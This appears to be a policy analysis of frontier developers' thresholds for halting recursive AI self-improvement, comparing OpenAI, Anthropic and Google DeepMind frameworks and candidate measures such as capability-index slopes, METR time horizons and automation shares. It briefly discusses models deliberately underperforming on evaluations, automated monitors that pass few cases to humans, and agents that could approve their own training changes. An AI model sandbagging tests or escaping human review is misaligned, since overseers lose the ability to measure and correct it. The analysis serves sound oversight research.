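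Google DeepMind published three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and September 2025. The third sets two levels for machine-learning research, which may have changed since. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

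The wording on acceleration has become less precise. The 2024 version gave the example of algorithmic progress tripling in pace. The second version replaced this with progress "substantially" faster than in 2020–2024, and the third referred only to historical rates. The automation level is more concrete, because one could in principle choose a team and test whether a model can replace it.

Google recommends stronger security at each level. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. For advanced research capabilities, this requirement covers large-scale internal deployment as well as release. Rejecting a safety case could therefore prevent Google from using a model's agents in its own research. That would interrupt the self-improvement loop more directly than OpenAI's requirements at High do, although Google could still train the next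 model by other means.

### The three policies compared

The table compares each policy with the six elements of a complete halting threshold. For OpenAI, it uses the Critical level.

| Element | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Skill of a research agent, or calendar time per model generation | Rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | Rate of AI progress, or ability to replace a research team |
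| Number | "Superhuman", or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate | "Substantially" above historical rates, or full automation at comparable cost |
| Evidence and decision rule | Test results and an overall judgement | Acceleration plausibly attributable to AI | Early-warning tests that flag an approaching level |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Anthropic, with possible external review of its Risk Reports | Google's internal governance bodies |
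| What stops | "Further development", with no stated scope | Nothing automatically | Release and large-scale internal use without an approved safety case |
| Restart condition | Specified safeguards that meet an undefined Critical standard | None, since nothing has to stop | An approved safety case |

Anthropic sets the clearest numerical threshold but does not require a halt when it is reached. OpenAI does require a halt, but it has no settled way to tell when that requirement applies. Google DeepMind has the most specific control on internal use, though it does not define its acceleration level numerically.

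### Objections to OpenAI's wording

The fullest critique of OpenAI's threshold is *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, from May 2026. It argues that the threshold would take effect too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress by its estimate. Its other objections concern the wording, and most also apply to the other two developers' thresholds.

The critique argues that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", given a way to compare one release with another, or said how long "several months" is. As evidence that progress is hard to measure, it cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms become more efficient, which it calls the best-measured trend. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. The critique concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the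 measurement uncertainty.

That conclusion goes a little too far for this trend. If two periods each had an uncertainty as wide as this one, and the errors went in opposite directions, a measured acceleration of 5x could mean a true one of only about 1.6x, which is still an acceleration. But a measured 2x could mean anything from about 0.6x, a slowdown, to more than 6x. This is a crude worst case, and a capability index may be more precise than estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Even so, the objection is more serious for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's, because detecting a smaller speedup requires a more precise measurement. Google DeepMind gives no figure to compare a measurement with.

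Another objection in the critique is that OpenAI certifies its own compliance. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators; outside organisations had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 card likewise lists outside evaluators in those two areas but only OpenAI's own tests for self-improvement. The framework provides for third-party evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and such evaluation is "available and feasible".

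A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows a problem with developers interpreting their own rules. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put required safeguards against misalignment in place after the model reached High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), OpenAI replied that the duty applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. Those words appear in the Preparedness Framework's description of the risk, but its list of safeguards has no such condition. A year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted the ambiguity and described these safeguards as "probably" required. Both readings are defensible, so OpenAI could choose between them after it had built the model.

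Self-certification is also a weakness of the other two policies. Anthropic has done the most to reduce it by letting the trust request an external review of a report, but such a review is not a binding decision that the company has crossed a threshold.

The critique's last objection is that OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival, which it calls an "escape hatch". It acknowledges that conditions apply, though OpenAI itself would assess whether the change increased the overall risk. Google DeepMind reserved a broader freedom in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic has little need for such a clause because its threshold does not require it to stop.

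As a replacement, the critique proposes halting when models reach a two-month time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This means that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would decide whether models had reached that point. The figure, which the critique calls somewhat arbitrary, is based on how long a good researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The proposal would settle the number and who decides, but someone would have to build and grade tasks that take a skilled person months, and a model's time horizon does not measure how much a developer relies on the model.

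Developers can act early even when a threshold is vaguely worded. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before designating the model Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a general, cautious practice in which OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI did the same for self-improvement, the lack of a precise measure could make the halt come sooner. But the company has not promised to do this every time.

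### Why developers keep the wording flexible

OpenAI's main reason is that test scores are uncertain evidence of what a model can do. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. Its assessors therefore also consider how sound the tests were and other evidence. A rule based on one score would be easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that scored just below the threshold.

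Anthropic's reasons come from experience with a more exact policy. In a review of its first year under the original version, it found several breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late so that it could improve the tests. It had replaced some placeholder tasks without clear authority. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these breaches posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

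The review supports flexible deadlines more than it supports flexible thresholds. The three-day delay probably did no harm, and a rigid rule that punished it would encourage rushed testing. But Anthropic could identify the delay as a breach only because the policy set a specific interval for evaluations instead of calling for them "regularly".

Developers also argue that thresholds need to change as they learn more. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and in April it clarified the ambiguity within six weeks of readers spotting it. In August, OpenAI wrote that its framework had to reflect the capabilities of future models and the environments in which they operate. This is a good reason to revise a threshold between models, but not to leave its terms undefined until a model is close to it. One of OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category is that the capability be measurable, with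 evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. By making self-improvement a tracked category, OpenAI accepted that such a measure could exist.

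## Choosing what to measure

At least six quantities could show how close a developer is to recursive self-improvement. They may change before or after AI doing research causes a sustained acceleration. Developers usually want high scores, but a threshold that would require them to stop work gives them a reason to report lower ones.

### The rate of progress

The most direct way to measure acceleration is to compare the slope of a capability index before and after a chosen date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the best-known index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty *D* and each AI model a capability *C*. The expected score is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If some models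 have taken both an old benchmark that every new model passes and a harder one, Epoch can place the two on the same scale. It fixes that scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's best score rose from 100 to 115 in the 18 months before the break date and from 115 to 133 in the 12 months after it. The slopes are 10 and 18 points a year, so the acceleration is 1.8x. (Analysts would normally fit a line through all the record-setting models instead of using the endpoints.) If the model that scored 133 is unreleased, and the best released model reached 127 ten months after the break, then counting only released models gives a slope of 14.4 points a year and an acceleration of about 1.4x. If the analyst includes the unreleased model but takes the baseline from only the last 12 months before the break, when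 the score rose 12 points, the acceleration is 1.5x.

Epoch's choice of anchor scores doesn't affect the ratio of the two slopes, because stretching the scale multiplies both equally. But the ratio assumes that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down, and there is no independent way to check this.

Real data are just as sensitive to these choices. Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but weaker model, was only one point above it, so any case that Anthropic had accelerated by then depended heavily on Mythos Preview. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in the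 autumn, counting unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the institute, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch's. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score from any developer had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious new break in the trend, while Anthropic's index steepened. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But outsiders can't recompute Anthropic's index without access to the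 internal tests.

The slope also doesn't show what caused an acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A threshold based on the slope alone could have stopped development because of a new training method, even if AI had not helped invent it.

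Some of the missing information might come from what Anthropic calls compute multipliers. In the company's video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown explains that a 4x multiplier lets 25 units of computing train a model that would otherwise need 100. Larger training runs can't explain why a developer finds multipliers faster, though extra chips for experiments might. Brown also describes the multipliers as a competitive advantage, so Anthropic has a reason to keep the details secret.

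An index may overstate real progress because it favours tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised this concern about Anthropic's index and added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. Work that passes a test may also fall short of being useful. METR's *Notes* include a finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

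The slope measures the acceleration itself, but it is a lagging indicator because it steepens only after the developer has built several better models. To limit manipulation, a policy would have to set the benchmarks, the baseline and the break date in advance, and require the developer to include every internal model.

### What one model can do

Testing a single model can give an earlier warning. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon can be much shorter if the required success rate is higher. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus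 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A developer that wanted to leave agents unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The tasks then began to be too easy for the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as calling this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

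A developer can't show that a model has crossed a threshold above the test's ceiling. One critique of OpenAI's framework proposed halting at a two-month time horizon, which is roughly 340 hours of work. That is more than twenty times the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Values below the ceiling can also change. The January task set raised Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, and in March METR corrected a modelling error, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. A developer that bases a threshold on the time horizon therefore has to specify the version of the test and what happens when METR revises it.

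The time horizon is a leading indicator because a model can have an ability before staff start to rely on it. How far it leads depends on how heavily the developer uses the model. METR warns that capable models may also distort the result by deliberately underperforming on evaluations, and it has been improving automated monitors to catch this.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how the company uses its models on Epoch AI's scale of automation. AI leads the work at AL4 and operates with no human in the loop at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By then more than 90% of the work involved AI as a collaborator or leader, but none of it had reached AL5.

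Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. The result can also depend on how the company divides the work. If Claude leads two of ten tasks, its share is 20%. Splitting each of those two into three raises the share to six of fourteen, or 43%, even though the work is the same. Weighting tasks by time or importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights. A developer near a halting threshold could lower the share by merging the tasks that AI leads.

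The share of merged code written by AI is easier to count but less informative. Anthropic's figure was 80% in May 2026, so it could rise only another 20 points, however much the company's use of AI changed. The measure also gives the same weight to a line in a routine configuration file as to a line in a new training method. Claude could write most of the code while leading a much smaller share of the research, because people were still telling it what to write.

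OpenAI's "research intern" milestone covers well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based its September 2026 announcement on its own measurements. Such an announcement doesn't show a rate of change, but OpenAI's spending figures do. According to a chart Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

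Spending can respond to a new model within days. Willison guesses that the jump from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But spending measures an input, so it rises if researchers leave agents running on useless work and falls if the agents become cheaper. Like the automation index, it is a leading indicator of acceleration but can't confirm it.

### How much faster researchers work

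People can badly misjudge their own productivity, so asking researchers about theirs is the easiest way to measure it but not a reliable one. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and METR's later data suggest that newer models do speed up developers materially, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether they are working faster or slower.

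METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the raw results probably understate the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. In one alternative, described in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could provide an upper bound on the gains.

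Anthropic has still relied on self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company judged the model primarily by surveying 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample and the questions' level of detail and framing. Later staff polls gave estimates as high as 12x, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

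Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer productivity from output instead. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so he uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β)

Here *Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of other work, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the other work stays the same, writing eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

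The estimate changes little when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they must have become much faster at it to produce eight times the code. In one such case, they code 23 times as fast and their output rises 2.75x. If code is a close substitute, they spend almost all their time coding, so a 4.2x coding speedup is enough to explain the same amount of code, and their output rises 3.07x.

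The eightfold figure is less certain, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4x. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and estimates a productivity gain of 1.84x to 2.08x. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, or exist because researchers enjoy making it.

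Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5x. His colleague Nate Rush objects to giving one metric so much weight. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and roughly half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's simple formula would then give a gain of only about 1.6x.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not give the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speedup equals the gain in researcher speed raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing raised to the power of 0.45. With computing held constant, 2.83x faster researchers produce only a 1.77x overall speedup, and doubling the overall pace requires researchers to be about 3.5x faster. If that rule is roughly right, a reliable measure of productivity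 would give advance warning of a doubling in the overall pace. But a target for lines of code would be easy to manipulate, since staff could change how much code they merge without changing their research.

### Trials on open research questions

Tests with known answers leave out much of what researchers do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions from two papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

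AI systems have done far better on narrower research tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Agents also outperformed two human researchers in Anthropic's April experiment, where people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The contrast suggests that agents are weakest on tasks that require deciding what counts as a useful result.

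Success in a trial like that of Kirgis and colleagues would therefore be a strong leading indicator. It would also be hard for a developer to fake if outsiders chose unpublished questions, because the model could not have learned the answers in training. But two case studies are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other approaches to their own question. Each trial also takes a lot of experts' time.

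Outside trials may also miss a developer's best models. Anthropic's acceleration in the autumn involved several unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a released model fails a trial in July, an internal one could still pass it in October. If a threshold relied on these trials, independent testers would need access to internal models.

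### Who sets the agenda and approves changes

Human control has no standard unit, but a developer could measure parts of it by using its records to count how many experiments people proposed, how many changes to code or training data a person approved before they took effect, and how many training runs an agent started on its own authority. People still direct research at OpenAI, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. However, The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

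A count of approvals can look perfect even when people examine very little. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at a time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reports. A second automated system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. The monitors may work well, but only about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached a person each week, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

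It would be more informative to test the people who approve the work. A comprehension audit asks them to explain the work without AI. A developer could also plant known errors in proposed changes and record how many its reviewers catch. Falling scores could warn that people were losing control before an agent formally took over any decision, though scores might fall only after progress had sped up. Developers could distort either test by preparing staff for it, so examiners would need to choose the questions and planted errors themselves.

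### Whether speed matters if people stay in control

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that only the loss of practical human control should be off limits. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. As far as Ball knows, strong recursion has never happened.

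Ball accepts METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he asks "who, exactly, is doing the specifying". He suspects that human researchers often specify the tasks, following objectives set by managers and executives. He also points out that Anthropic's agents run on inference compute (the computing used to operate models after training), which every leading developer has increased enormously. Money for chips therefore still limits how fast the process can go.

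He thinks weak recursion could speed up progress sharply over the coming year and raise risks in areas such as cryptography and biomedicine. He therefore wants large developers to admit outside evaluators, disclose serious incidents and undergo audits. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because it would remove tools that safety work needs, such as automated monitoring of agents, and would delay better medicines and materials.

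The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, focuses on how developers organize AI development work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A configuration could include which systems an agent may change and whose approval it needs. For example, a rule could treat an agent that suggests a change to training code differently from one that makes the change, tests it and starts the next training run on its own. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds that developers can act on and to develop ways of monitoring and escalating concerns, though it acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on what the oversight should look like.

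An examiner could check many configurations by looking at access permissions, without estimating how fast capabilities are improving. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed an extreme rule of this type in June 2026, in a post that Willison reproduces. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for frontier AI research, though everyone else could use it. Howard opposes slowing recursive self-improvement, but argued that a leading laboratory that claims to want a slowdown should keep its staff from using its best model.

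Speed can weaken control even if permissions and approval rules stay the same. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 1,000 lines of code, or 36 seconds a line. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the reviewer's hours stay the same, that falls to 4.5 seconds a line. A person still approves every change, but the approval gives much less assurance that the code is sound. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which it takes to mean that when one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part becomes the limit.

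Ball's supporters could reply that a bottleneck in review is itself a safeguard, because progress can't outrun people if every change has to wait for one of them. That is true only while the developer lets the queue grow, and a company in a race has good reason to shorten it by approving changes faster or giving more of the review to AI. Claude already reviews proposed code changes at Anthropic. It may catch bugs that a tired person would miss, but people then need to know when to trust its judgement. Ball wants people to remain in control "in actual fact", as well as in name, so his own standard gives a reason to measure speed. But speed alone can't settle whether people are in control, because a developer with excellent review might handle a doubling safely and one with poor review could lose control at a much lower rate.

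### Which measures suit a warning and which suit a halt

A warning can use a noisy measure that changes early, since a false warning might lead to some extra testing. A halt needs a measure that is closely tied to the harm and hard to manipulate, because a false halt could set the developer back by months and make it less willing to keep its promise to halt.

| Measure | Timing relative to acceleration | How a developer or model could distort it | Best use |
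|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a capability index | Lags | Leaving out unreleased models, or changing the baseline | Halt, with a finding on attribution |
| Time horizon | Leads, up to the ceiling of the tests | Deliberate underperformance by the model | Warning |
| Share of research that AI leads | Leads | Merging or reclassifying tasks | Warning |
| Researcher productivity | Can lead, but self-reports are unreliable | Framing a survey, or changing how much code staff merge | Supporting evidence for a warning |
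| Trials on open research questions | Leads | Withholding the best internal model | Warning |
| Human control | Can fail before or after acceleration | Approving work without understanding it | Halt |

Either of the two halting conditions should be enough to require a halt. If a halt required both, a developer could keep accelerating as long as staff signed off on every change, and one whose measured pace looked normal could continue after its researchers had stopped understanding the work. A rule on control can also include configurations that require a halt as soon as anyone finds them, such as an agent that can approve its own changes to the training process.

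The warnings should trigger more frequent measurement of the slope and audits of the people who approve the work. Even frequent measurement will detect an acceleration only after it has begun, so the halt threshold has to be lower than the speed at which people would lose control.

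## Setting the number early enough to stop in time

AI keeps improving while a developer finds out that it has crossed a threshold, decides what to do and winds the work down. The threshold has to be low enough that any progress made in the meantime is still safe. The amount of progress depends partly on whether AI's help with research can sustain an acceleration by itself.

### When feedback sustains itself

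Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Written as a growth rate, it is:

*g* ∝ *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the symbols stand for the following:

- *A* is the level of AI technology, here algorithmic efficiency. A developer that needs half as much computing to train an equally good model has doubled *A*.
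- *g* is the growth rate of *A*.
- *R* is research input, which includes researchers, AI agents and the chips they use.
- λ is how strongly growth responds to research input. If λ is 0.5, the developer needs four times the input to double growth, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same input produces half the growth once *A* has quadrupled.

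When only people do research, *R* grows only if the developer hires more of them or buys more chips. Suppose better AI also adds to research input, so that *R* grows as *A*^s, where *s* is the strength of that effect. Substituting this for *R* gives *g* ∝ *A*^(λs − β), so progress speeds up if λ*s* is greater than β and slows down if λ*s* is less than β.

If λ and β are both 0.5, the growth rate of *A* rises only when *s* exceeds 1. Both cases here assume that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If *s* is 0.6, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 13%, and the next three doublings take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. AI is helping, but progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people or chips. If *s* is 1.4, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, and the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If the equation kept holding in this second case, *A* would double infinitely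 many times in less than eight years, so some factor the equation omits would have to limit growth.

### Crossing the line unseen

Mikhail Burtsev expresses a similar condition as a single number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*:

R_AI = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The term χ is the fraction of this gain that survives review, integration and training and reaches a successor model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The number works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

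With invented values of *a* = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, the number is 0.75. If the developer then reorganises its reviews so that χ rises to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2, but tests of the model would show no change because the model is the same.

Burtsev argues that the capability curve may not show when R_AI passes 1, the point above which progress amplifies itself. Suppose improvements take six months to return as faster research, and that without any feedback an extra lead would shrink by 63% in a year. By his equation, that lead would take nearly 11 years to double if R_AI were 1.1, but only about 16 months if it were 2. Just above 1, self-amplification is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. Fast progress can also be mistaken for self-amplification, because a developer that buys many more chips can progress quickly with R_AI well below 1.

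Several organisations can also cross the threshold jointly. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each unit of improvement at one produces 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other, through published results, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each unit then produces 1.1 units in total, so improvements grow across the pair. If each laboratory measured only its own feedback, it would find 0.7, which is below 1, and see no reason to halt.

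Secrecy can weaken this link. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions of METR's study partly on the grounds that the details could show others how to go faster. If secrecy cut the transfer in the example from 0.4 to 0.2, the figure for the pair would fall to 0.9. McCandlish accepts that this secrecy also makes METR's work harder to check.

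The delay in the loop limits its speed. If R_AI is 2, a lead can't double faster than once per delay, however much research the developer does. This gives some support to the waiting period Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. On a six-month cycle, 14 days adds about 8% to the delay, while 60 to 90 days adds a third to a half. Such a wait slows the loop but doesn't bring R_AI below 1.

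Burtsev has no direct estimates of *a* or χ and presents his scenarios as illustrations, but they show that keeping R_AI below 1 does not guarantee safety. In one scenario, R_AI never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, from a baseline of 96 years. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

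### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues try to put real values into the condition. They break the feedback into three links and multiply them. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

The first link is the return to research, λ/β in the notation above. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. On Epoch's capability index, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so this link has a value of 6.5. The third is how much research effort rises with capability, and they found almost no direct evidence for this.

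They therefore calculate how large the third link would have to be to meet the condition. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% a point. That is below the 15% required and makes *s* about 0.6, as in the slowing example above. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa argues that Anthropic's researchers have plausibly exceeded a twofold gain, but a twofold gain would give only about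 4% a point.

But these are averages over more than a year, and the condition depends on the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, a doubling would exceed 15% a point. It would be reckless to conclude this from informal polls, especially as researchers' work is only one input to research. But Anthropic could measure the gap between the models much better than outsiders can, and a small error in that measurement would change whether the result exceeds 15%.

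In a METR note that shares the paper's title, two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026). The calibration is too uncertain to determine by itself whether a developer must stop.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that AI research needs chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. If a developer had ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results. The third link would then weaken just as AI labour became plentiful. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

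The benefits of better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If developers stopped building larger clusters, some of this progress might stop too.

A bottleneck could also limit self-improvement to a short spurt instead of the explosion some people expect. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training overall only 1.8 times as efficient, and even an infinite improvement would no more than double it. METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains nearly levelled off after a few thousand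 dollars of spending per run.

Each of these points has an answer. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, although this loop is slower. A developer short of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. In its autumn study of Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

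A developer can set a halting threshold without knowing how long an acceleration would last. If a limited supply of chips would end the acceleration after two years, that is little help to a developer that needs to stop within six months and so needs to know how far AI will advance in that time.

### How much progress gets through

Suppose a developer crosses its threshold when the acceleration is *m*, and the acceleration then doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the pace is *m* × 2^(t/d). Adding this up over a response time of *T* months gives the progress that happens before the work stops:

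months of former progress = (*m* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

"Former progress" means progress at the pace of the threshold's baseline period. ln 2 is about 0.69. If *d* and *T* are both six months, the second bracket equals 1, so a threshold of 2x allows about 17 months of former progress and a threshold of 5x allows about 43 months. The table keeps *d* at six months and varies the threshold and *T*.

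| Response time | Threshold of 1.5x | Threshold of 2x | Threshold of 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 2.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 months | 5.4 months | 7.2 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 17 months | 43 months |
| 12 months | 39 months | 52 months | 130 months |

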